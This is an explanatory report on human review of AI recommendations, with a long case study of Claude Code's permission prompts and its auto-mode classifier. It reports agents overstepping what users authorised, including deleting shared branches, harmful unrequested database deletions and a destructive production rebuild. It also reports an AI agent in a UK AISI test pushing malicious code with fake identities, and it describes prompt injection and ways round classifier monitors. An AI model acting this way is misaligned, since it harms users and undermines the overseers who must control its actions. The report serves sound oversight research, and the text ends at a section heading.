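# Human review of AI recommendations: reflexive approval, deliberate evaluation and full automation

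## The three arrangements and how to measure them

In human review of AI recommendations, an AI system proposes a decision or an action and a person must accept it before it takes effect. The proposal may be a diagnosis, a change to a computer program, a shortlist of job applicants or a payment. Regulators rely heavily on this arrangement. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI output, cites the European Union's AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, and notes that such provisions assume reviewers can still scrutinise what they approve, however much of it there is.

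Suppose a clerk in an accounts department reviews payments on a screen that shows the scanned invoice on the left and, on the right, the supplier, bank account, due date and amount as the AI has read them. The AI recommends paying $1,240, but the invoice asks for only $240. The clerk can approve or refuse the payment. A clerk who compares the two halves of the screen will refuse, but one who has approved two hundred correct payments since the morning, and now approves each one as soon as it appears, will send the supplier $1,000 too much. If the AI had read the invoice correctly, both clerks would have approved the payment, and the company's records would show no difference between them.

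### Reflexive approval, deliberate evaluation and full automation

The two clerks differ in whether their answer would have changed had the recommendation been wrong. In reflexive approval, or rubber-stamping, the reviewer accepts a recommendation without examining the case, and so would have accepted a wrong one too. In deliberate evaluation, the reviewer examines the evidence in the case, so the answer depends on whether the recommendation is right. Under full automation, the recommendation takes effect without a person accepting it. A second model or a simple rule may still check the first system's action in the person's place and allow or block it. In the accounts department, such a rule might block any payment larger than the supplier's highest invoice so far.

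A single approval does not show whether the reviewer would have rejected a wrong recommendation. Review time is a poor guide too, because an experienced clerk can compare two figures in a second, while a tired one can look at the screen for a minute and take in nothing. Whether a reviewer would catch an error may also depend on the type of error. A clerk who always compares the amounts but never the account numbers evaluates the amounts deliberately and approves the account numbers reflexively, with the same click. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a given reviewer would catch a given class of errors than to classify reviewers as careful or careless.

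Monitoring with a power to intervene differs from approval in what happens when the person does nothing. If the clerk goes to lunch, payments that need approval wait, but payments that are only monitored go out. Auditing a sample happens after payment. An auditor who checks fifty of last month's payments may recover some money and may discover that the AI misreads one supplier's invoices, but can't stop those payments from going out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the common names "in the loop" for approval and "on the loop" for monitoring. It rates approval as the strongest and slowest form of control, and one that degrades into rubber-stamping as the volume rises. It describes approving every action as impossible for an AI agent that plans and acts through a long task.

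The phrase "human oversight" covers all three arrangements. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce risk. In its scheme, a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient exercises real-time oversight. A designer who follows many cases to see whether the model's performance is drifting exercises systemic oversight, and an officer who enforces regulations and contracts exercises compliance oversight. A hospital can therefore truthfully claim human oversight of a system even if nobody can stop its individual errors. In this report, a system that people only monitor or audit later counts as fully automated, because its recommendations take effect without anyone accepting them. European law has its own definition of human involvement.

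Engineers have long graded automation by who may act. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles. Its ten levels run from the person doing everything to the computer acting and ignoring the person. At level five the computer acts if the person approves, at level six it acts unless the person stops it in time, and at level seven it acts and then informs the person. Both clerks work at level five. The scale describes who has the authority to act but doesn't cover what people do before they use that authority, so moving a system down from level seven to level five doesn't necessarily make it safer.

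### Catch rate, false override rate and approval rate

Two rates measure the counterfactual. The catch rate, h, is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer stops or corrects. The false override rate, f, is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly refuses or changes. A reviewer who approves everything has h = 0 and f = 0. A reviewer who refuses at random has h = f, because right and wrong recommendations are equally likely to be refused. Only a gap between h and f shows that the reviewer's answer depends on the case.

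Most organisations know neither. They know the approval rate, the share of all recommendations that reviewers accept, because they can count it without finding out which recommendations were right. If the AI is wrong in a share p of cases, then

approval rate = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − h).

The first product is the correct recommendations that the reviewer approves, and the second is the wrong ones that the reviewer approves. Very different reviewers can have the same total. The table below uses an example of 10,000 recommendations, of which 300 (3%) are wrong.

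| Reviewer | Wrong ones stopped (of 300) | Correct ones refused (of 9,700) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 300 | 0 | 97% |
| Catches half of the errors | 150 | 150 | 97% |
| Refuses 3% at random | 9 | 291 | 97% |

Users of one coding agent, a program that writes and runs software, approved 97% of its permission prompts. That figure alone is consistent with every row of the table, but an approval rate does limit how large h can be. A reviewer can't catch more errors than there are refusals, so h is at most the refusal rate divided by p. If a clerk refuses 0.5% of payments and 3% are wrong, the clerk catches at most one error in six, even if every refusal was justified.

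A high catch rate can mislead as well, since a reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, therefore treats checking as a problem in signal detection, the theory of telling a signal from noise. It combines the two rates in a measure of sensitivity,

d′ = Φ⁻¹(h) − Φ⁻¹(f),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve, in standard deviations. The random refuser has a d′ of zero. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors and wrongly refuses 1% of correct recommendations has a d′ of about 2.3, and so does one who catches 84% and wrongly refuses 9%. The two are equally good at telling right from wrong and differ only in how much suspicion it takes to make them refuse. A test that scored the catch rate alone would rank them far apart, and would teach candidates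 to be suspicious.

Even a correct refusal may be luck. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an experiment with language models as overseers, counts the rejection of a wrong recommendation as a "right-reason" hit only if the overseer also names the criterion that the recommendation violated. The same measure would work with people. A clerk who refuses the $1,240 payment because the supplier's logo looks odd has stopped an error without comparing the amounts.

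Published figures need careful reading because papers define their terms differently. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses "hit rate" for the share of correct advice that people accept and "false alarm rate" for the share of incorrect advice they accept. This is nearly the reverse of how *Beyond Accuracy* uses the terms. *Beyond AI advice* also counts only cases in which the person's first judgement differed from the AI's. This restriction is sensible because when someone had already reached the same answer, their agreement doesn't show whether they relied on the advice.

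To measure h, an organisation has to know which recommendations were wrong. It can have experts re-examine a sample of approved cases, or it can place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real cases. Small samples give imprecise estimates. If a clerk catches 15 of 30 seeded errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 68%. With only a few errors, catch rates of 0% or 100% are common and make d′ infinite, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* applies a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the total number of errors. With this correction, a clerk who catches five out of five scores 92%.

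### What a review is worth

A catch rate becomes good or bad only beside the costs. Let L be the loss from an error that nobody catches, M the loss from a wrong refusal, and c the cost of the review itself. Compared with letting every recommendation take effect, the net benefit of review per item is

p·h·L − (1 − p)·f·M − c.

For the invoices, suppose the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, an error costs $1,000, and a wrong refusal costs $20 in delay and phone calls. Suppose also that the clerk wrongly refuses 1% of correct payments and that a review costs $0.50, which is one minute of work at $30 an hour. Wrong refusals then cost just under 20 cents per invoice and the clerk's time costs 50 cents, for a total of about 70 cents. Each percentage point of catch rate saves 20 cents per invoice, so review breaks even at a catch rate of about 3.5%.

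That threshold is very low, and a clerk who misses four errors in five still saves the company about $3.30 per invoice. But the formula compares the clerk with no check at all. Suppose an automated check, such as a rule comparing each amount with the supplier's past invoices, catches 60% of errors, wrongly blocks 2% of correct payments and costs one cent. Its net benefit is about $11.60 per invoice, so it would be the better purchase even though the clerk's review is well worth its cost. The clerk would need to catch about 61% of errors to match it.

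The company could keep both the rule and the clerk. After the rule has screened the payments, errors make up about 0.8% of those that reach the clerk, and the clerk's break-even catch rate rises to about 8.5%. Whether the clerk reaches that rate depends on which errors remain. If the rule has removed the obvious ones, a clerk who used to catch one error in five may now catch hardly any.

Purely reflexive approval has h = 0 and f = 0, so its net benefit is −c. The company gets the same results as full automation, but it pays an extra fifty cents per invoice and has an employee's name on every payment. Gaube and colleagues warn of this outcome, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

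The break-even catch rate is sensitive to the other inputs. If the AI is wrong in only 0.1% of cases and nothing else changes, the clerk must catch about 70% of errors to justify the same fifty cents. If an error costs $20 instead of $1,000, even catching every error would not justify it. A clerk should refuse a payment when the chance that it is wrong exceeds M/(L + M), which is about 2% with the invoice figures. Of the two equally sensitive reviewers described above, the one who catches 84% of errors and wrongly refuses 9% of correct payments is worth about $14.50 per invoice, and the more trusting one about $9.30.

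*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads financial documents, uses a similar formula. A field has probability q of being correct and probability r of still being wrong after review, and review is better than immediate acceptance if and only if q < 1 − r − c/L. Setting q to 1 − p and r to p(1 − h) gives p·h·L > c, which is the formula above without the term for wrong refusals. The paper concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every field. A misread account number and a misread footnote deserve different treatment even when the software reports equal confidence in both.

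*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) instead starts with people reviewing every transaction and works out the value of automating some of them. The gains are the review costs saved and the fraud that the system blocks but reviewers would have missed. The losses are the fraud that the system approves but reviewers would have caught, and the trouble caused to legitimate customers whom the system blocks. The reviewers' catch rate affects both the gains and the losses. The less fraud they catch, the less a company loses by automating, so an argument for keeping human review is circular if it simply assumes that reviewers are good at catching fraud.

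All these formulas treat h as fixed, but it varies with the time spent on each case. At one minute each, a clerk can review 480 invoices in an eight-hour day. If 960 arrive, either half of them wait or each gets thirty seconds. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that review becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds capacity, and that generative AI makes this likely where outsiders can easily produce more material while the number of reviewers grows slowly. A manager who halves c by halving the time per case should expect h to fall too.

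### Two benchmarks: the AI alone and the person alone

An organisation can compare a reviewer and an AI working together with the reviewer working alone, to see whether the AI helps, or with the AI working alone, to see whether the reviewer helps. The two comparisons often give different results, and advocates of a system tend to report the more favourable one.

The broadest evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and update as new experiments on generative AI appear. Across 1,955 effects from 420 papers, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. Only 171 of the effects came with a measurement of the AI alone. In these, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. An earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024),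 mostly of older and non-generative systems, found the same pattern. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two.

The average combines two opposite results. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in the 2024 data, the combination scored 0.46 above the better partner when the person was stronger and 0.54 below it when the AI was stronger. On average, reviewers who know more than the AI use it well, while those who know less make some of its good answers worse. As AI systems improve, more reviewers will be the weaker partner.

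These results are not enough to justify removing the weaker partner. They vary enormously between experiments, so the pooled figures predict little about any one workplace. In many of the experiments, people and AI also worked jointly on a task, with no accept-or-refuse step at the end. Average performance also depends on how the experimenters chose to weigh mistakes, and a reviewer who slightly lowers overall accuracy may still be worth having if they stop the few errors with a large L. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different sub-tasks, though they caution that the comparison does not establish a cause.

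### Automation bias, complacency and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself, even when other evidence contradicts the suggestion. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system gave no warning. The clerk who pays $1,240 on a $240 invoice commits an error of commission. A clerk who pays an invoice twice because the software failed to flag the duplicate commits an error of omission.

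The classic demonstration is an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Skitka describes the method in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, where they had to keep a symbol on a moving target and respond to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events and recommended the wrong response to six others. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right.

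Students with the aid missed 41% of the six events it did not announce, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong directive, students followed it 65% of the time, although they could have seen the error by glancing at the gauges. They also underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94% for both announcing events and giving directives.

The experiment also provides both benchmarks. Out of 100 events, students with the aid handled 88.7 correctly and students without it 83.7, so the aid helped. But a student who always followed the aid would have handled 88 correctly. Students with the aid corrected between five and six of its twelve errors, a catch rate of 47%, but mishandled about five of the 88 events on which it was right, so their judgment added a net gain of only 0.7 events.

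Skitka's group then tested remedies on 144 more students. Adding a second crew member, showing the word "Verify" beside each directive, and telling students that they must verify every directive all made no difference to either type of error. Only training that explained the two types of error helped. Students who had it followed 2.6 of six wrong directives, against 3.8 after ordinary training, but it did not reduce omissions. Professionals in a more realistic simulator did no better than these students, who were earning course credit. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) recounts that virtually all the pilots in one trial shut down an engine after a false fire warning, though they said afterwards that such a warning alone was not enough reason to do so.

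Skitka's explanations include people's preference for the least mental effort, their tendency to work less hard when they share a task, and their deference to the computer as an authority. The students' answers fit the second explanation, since those who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn, however, that "over-reliance" can misdescribe what happened and so lead to the wrong remedy. The favoured responses, training and new procedures, do not address some of the causes. For instance, a clerk who cannot open the original invoice can rely only on the AI.

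Complacency is a lapse in attention that overlaps with automation bias. A person stops watching a system closely because it has worked well so far, which is understandable. If the AI misreads one invoice in a thousand, a clerk can skip comparing the invoices with the AI's readings for days without any consequence, and each uneventful approval can make the clerk more likely to skip the next comparison.

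People can also trust AI advice too little. In algorithm aversion, they reject advice from an algorithm that they would have accepted from a person. This is common after they have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and it raises the false override rate. A milder form is giving the advice too little weight. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, because the radiologists underweighted them and treated them as independent of their own judgement. In other experiments, people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's. People therefore have no general bias for or against algorithms that a designer could correct, and a measure that makes reviewers more suspicious will raise both h and f unless it also gives them better evidence.

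### The loss of skill and awareness

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why people who mostly watch a machine become bad at correcting it. Bainbridge wrote about chemical plants and flight decks, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to take over when something went wrong. Skills and knowledge of the process fade without practice, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again on the day of the fault. The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the process, which manual operators built up by coming into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. The usual remedy at the time was to make operators keep a log, but Bainbridge remarked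 that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a reviewer can tick a box to confirm having read a file without taking in what it says.

Bainbridge also thought it would be a mistake to raise the failure rate artificially to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. Seeding errors to measure clerks is a similar practice, so a company that does it has reason to seed only a few and to reveal each one afterwards.

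Bainbridge's hardest objection is that a company sets an "impossible task" when it installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator has no clear standard for judging them. This objection applies to a reviewer who has only the AI's own evidence and is less skilled at reading it. But review is possible where checking an answer is easier than producing it, or where the reviewer has information that the AI lacks. A clerk can see that $240 and $1,240 are different numbers even if the software reads invoices more accurately over a whole year, and may know from a telephone call that the supplier has changed banks.

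## Permission prompts in a coding agent

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and Claude Code carries it out by reading files, editing them and running shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. These commands can do anything from running a harmless test to deleting a database. Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked the developer before running either kind. A second AI model now normally decides, and Anthropic defends the change with an experiment that tested people and the model at the same approval step.

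### From the prompt to the classifier

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in Manual mode pauses for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Reading files in the project folder needs no approval. The developer can approve the command, refuse it, or tell the program not to ask again. Developers can also write allow-rules, which let through every command of a certain form, or switch to bypassPermissions mode, in which almost everything runs without approval.

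Claude Code's auto mode is full automation with an automated check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering report from March 2026, describes three tiers of actions. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, run immediately, and so do actions covered by a narrow allow-rule. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because the developer can inspect and undo them later. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks the action.

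The classifier works in two stages. The first answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material and makes the final decision. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two together wrongly blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage also lets through a larger share of dangerous actions. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

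The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions from the conversation. Anthropic removes the agent's own commentary so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker may have planted instructions (prompt injection). A separate filter scans that material before the agent reads it. These removals can leave the classifier without information it needs. If a user asks Claude to cancel a job and Claude names job "abc123", the classifier can't determine whether Claude looked up the ID or invented it. Anthropic has since added some context, such as whether code is about to go to a public site and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

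More than twenty default rules describe what to block. They cover irreversible deletion, sending private data outside, switching off logs or other defences, running code from untrusted sources, and skipping review of changes to shared systems. The classifier also has to judge what the user authorised. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a program), and it started deleting branches on the shared server. The classifier should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

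When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer for approval, or stops if nobody is there to ask.

### Approval fatigue in the usage data

Anthropic built auto mode because of approval fatigue, in which people who must approve many actions stop paying close attention to them. In March 2026 it reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) puts the figure at 97% by August and says that a rate so high suggests many users are approving reflexively. But an approval rate alone doesn't show whether users are reflexive or attentive. The rise from 93% is also hard to interpret, because Claude may have proposed fewer bad commands or the mix of people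 still using the prompts may have changed.

Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence that they find them a burden. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands. Anthropic puts rules that allow any command at 5%, and rules that allow a whole programming language, such as Python, at another 43%. A Python program can delete files or send data away just as a shell command can, so the language rules are less narrow than they look. About 62% of users had bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

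For a quarter of sessions, then, the realistic alternative to the classifier was no review. Sessions without review also appear in incident reports. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a paper on how agents handle files, examined 290 such reports and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 incidents. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, including some of the same incidents, the prompt had shown the command but not its effect on the files.

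*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, argues that a tool should not take repeated approval as a sign that the user wants it to approve the same thing in future, because the approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. People who stop approving each action may still pay attention. In an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions, reported in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users had moved from approving actions to monitoring them. They approved actions automatically more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often.

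### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic measured the catch rate with seeded errors. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so the command could not run. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with the classifier's decisions on the same commands.

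The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed six that they refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a person review whatever the classifier allowed would have raised the catch rate in this study only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Like the invoice clerk who reviews what a rule has let through, the person would have been left with the harder errors. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed.

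The testers' catch rate also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than the same people over time. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Even so, the fall is what one would expect from approval fatigue.

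Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because about five testers in six approved a clearly dangerous command early in the session, when they had seen few prompts. By comparison, Skitka's students, who could check directives against a flight simulator's gauges, refused about a third of the wrong ones.

### How far the result carries

Anthropic sells Claude Code and has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. It says in the same announcement that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program). In a blog post with the same title as the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that confirmation fatigue is real and that a classifier works better than constant prompting. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and asked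 for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

The testers differed from ordinary users in ways that could bias the result in either direction. They had no project of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful. They also didn't know what a developer would know about their own project, such as which folder holds the only copy of something. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, and the command was clearly dangerous, so the study may overstate how often people catch subtler problems at work. Even if developers at work caught such commands three times as often as the testers did, they would catch about 41%, less than half the share that the classifier caught.

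A fair comparison also requires the false override rate, but Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands or how often the August classifier blocked them. The nearest substitutes are the 3% of prompts that ordinary users refuse and the 0.4% of staff actions that the March classifier wrongly blocked. These give a d′ of about 0.8 for the testers and 3.9 for the classifier. Both values combine data from different people, commands and software versions. But even if the classifier wrongly blocked 5% of harmless commands, its d′ would be about 2.9. Its false blocks also do little harm (M is small in the net-benefit formula), since Claude usually tries another way.

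Counting blocks doesn't fill this gap. In *Running auto mode in production*, a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. It may be, but the figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks.

The classifier does much worse when the danger depends on what the user meant. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the version of auto mode available in the spring on 128 requests whose purpose was clear but whose limits were not. Of the 253 resulting actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits to project files, which the classifier never examines. Overall, auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions. The classifier examined the other 160 actions and blocked about 30% of the unsafe ones and 32% of the safe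 ones, which is no better than blocking at random (a d′ of roughly zero).

Ji and colleagues deliberately chose difficult requests, and Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since, so these figures are a poor guide to a typical session today. They are consistent with Anthropic's analysis of the classifier's misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks Claude to clean up a pull request has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A person can add the most when a request is ambiguous, because the user knows what they meant.

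Anthropic's other evidence is weaker than the experiment. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, and only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

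However, users chose their own mode, and Anthropic's documentation recommends Manual mode for sensitive work, so the manual sessions may have been riskier to begin with. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, so if the pipeline flags harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, auto mode's percentage falls without any improvement in safety. The grading model may also make mistakes. The comparison points in the same direction as the experiment but would not be convincing on its own.

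Outside firms tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, supplied synthetic attacks that Anthropic used to improve the classifier, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tested planted instructions, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks switched off, so most of that resistance came from the models rather than the classifier. Willison described an attack that might still work, in which the agent follows a software package's instructions to fetch some files with a second program, which steals the user's data.

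Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. The 13.6% human catch rate it recently reported comes from a study of people working through a stream of mostly routine prompts, not of engineers who stop to examine one change to a live database. According to the March report, auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who really does check every action carefully. One Gusto engineer interviewed by Vorwerck uses auto mode for most tasks but checks each call by hand when a session touches production systems. How much such a reviewer catches has not been measured.

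### Why developers examine plans and not commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for the whole task before it starts. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that users examine plans more closely. A simpler explanation is that a plan is a draft, and rejecting it is an ordinary way to ask for a better one. A plan can also differ from what the developer wanted in many ways, while most commands are routine.

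Interviews support this explanation. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers treated planning as a negotiation in which they questioned the agent's choices, sent plans back with more detail, and sometimes wrote the crucial piece of code themselves to show what they wanted. But they rarely watched the agent while it worked, and those who looked at its log mostly skimmed it.

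So the 39% doesn't measure how often developers catch harmful plans, since many of the rejected plans may have been harmless first drafts. It is still some evidence of deliberate evaluation. A developer who objects to how a plan divides up the code must have read that part of the plan, but a developer can approve a command without reading it. To find out whether developers also notice danger in plans, an experimenter would have to add a harmful step to some plans, as the vendor did with the prompts.

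Plans are also easier to evaluate. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that users get the most information when they approve plans or file edits, and the least when they approve single commands, often a raw line of text. Even careful reading of that line may not help. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?* that the same command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, so even an attentive developer may have no way of knowing what it will do. Alberdi's warning about the term "over-reliance" applies here, since telling this developer to concentrate harder would not help.

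The frequency of permission prompts also matters. Anthropic estimates that developers make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to them, often in the middle of other work. By contrast, developers review a plan at the start, when they are already thinking about what the task requires.

The difference does not seem to be between careful and careless people. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve several types of risky action without close review,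 including destructive commands.

Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relied on self-reports and can't establish causation, but it gives little reason to expect warnings alone to make people read the prompts.

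Reviewing only the plan is risky because the agent may not follow it. Several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated a good plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done. Reviewing only the steps is also risky, because the user may not see where they lead. Tech Policy Press' *When AI agents fail people ask the wrong question about why* observes that a user can approve forty-seven operations in a row this way, and describes a thirteen-hour outage that followed an agent's decision to delete and rebuild a production environment. It would be sensible for the developer, who knows what the task is for, to review the plan, and for the classifier, which doesn't tire, to review the individual commands. Claude Code now makes that possible, although Anthropic's study tested only the review of commands.

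### Redesigning the agent around the reviewer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also start from approval fatigue but reach a different conclusion, blaming the design of the agents. Users have to pursue their own goals while authorising actions, following a plan with many steps and anticipating what could go wrong, on screens that present the agent's activity in a form that suits the agent. They add that "oversight degrades the overseer", because extended use of AI wears down the attention and skill that oversight requires.

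This is Bainbridge's argument applied to agents, with an added feedback loop through training. Companies train and evaluate AI systems partly on whether users approve of the results, and tired users tend to approve whatever reads smoothly. If a company counts those approvals as successes, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve and hard to question, which would make the next round of review worse. This could happen without anyone intending it. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and do not measure it.

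They propose many remedies. Before a consequential action, the agent could ask the user to record their own view or to state what assumption the approval rests on. It could also finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes for review at once. The employer could plant known errors and send reviewers who miss one for a break or retraining. The employer could also enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them do some of the work without AI. They also suggest tracking whether reviews get faster while approval rates stay the same, though they admit that this is a form of workplace surveillance.

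They also want to separate roles, so that the person who approves an action is not the one who benefits from it. A developer waiting for Claude to finish a task does benefit, because every refusal delays the result. An outside reviewer has no such reason to approve. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but the project's human maintainer refused it. In several of the agents' attempts during these tests, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on "human vigilance".

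Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks and limits on what needs approval, to save people's attention for decisions that need judgement. The two sides disagree about whether better design can make people good enough at those decisions for human review to be worthwhile. Anthropic's experiment suggests that some of the remedies would achieve little by themselves. Breaks and rotation can at best return reviewers to their fresh state, in which they caught about 17%. Reminders have a poor record too, since telling Skitka's students to verify every directive made no difference. Batch review looks more promising because it changes what the reviewer can see. Mitchell and colleagues do not test their recommendations as a whole, and they acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike designs that reduce over-reliance.

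They answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Another objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on the approval of tired reviewers could make systems worse. Neither reply answers Anthropic's case for auto mode, which requires only that the classifier catch more than the person would at the same step. That case doesn't require perfect agents or assume that people can't adapt.

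Their point about skill is harder to dismiss, because auto mode still depends on people for production changes and for sessions in which the classifier keeps blocking the agent. After three blocks in a row, Claude Code hands approvals back to a developer who may not have looked at a command for hours.

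## Physicians listening to heart sounds: judging before or after the AI

Mitchell and colleagues suggested that a coding agent could ask users to record their own view before a consequential action. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a family of designs that make people think for themselves when they make a decision. Doctors used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose long before they had AI. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Judging first did not help the physicians and medical students in their study, who classified heart sounds with the help of an AI that kept getting worse.

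### Why the order might matter

An anchor is a first piece of information that pulls later judgements towards it. A physician who reads "abnormal" before playing a recording may listen for a murmur and hear one in an ambiguous noise. If they listen first, they have to decide for themselves what the noise is, and can then compare their answer with the AI's. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, a post by researchers who tested advice on chest X-rays, observes that doctors often ask a colleague only after reviewing the case themselves. Advice from an automated system may instead lead them to look for whatever confirms it.

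People can also anchor on their first judgement. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries of customer reviews, the summaries influenced people most when read before the reviews. People who read the reviews first often did not change their opinion. A physician who has already settled on a wrong answer may likewise keep it when the AI is right. Judging first could therefore raise the false override rate along with the catch rate.

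### The first experiments

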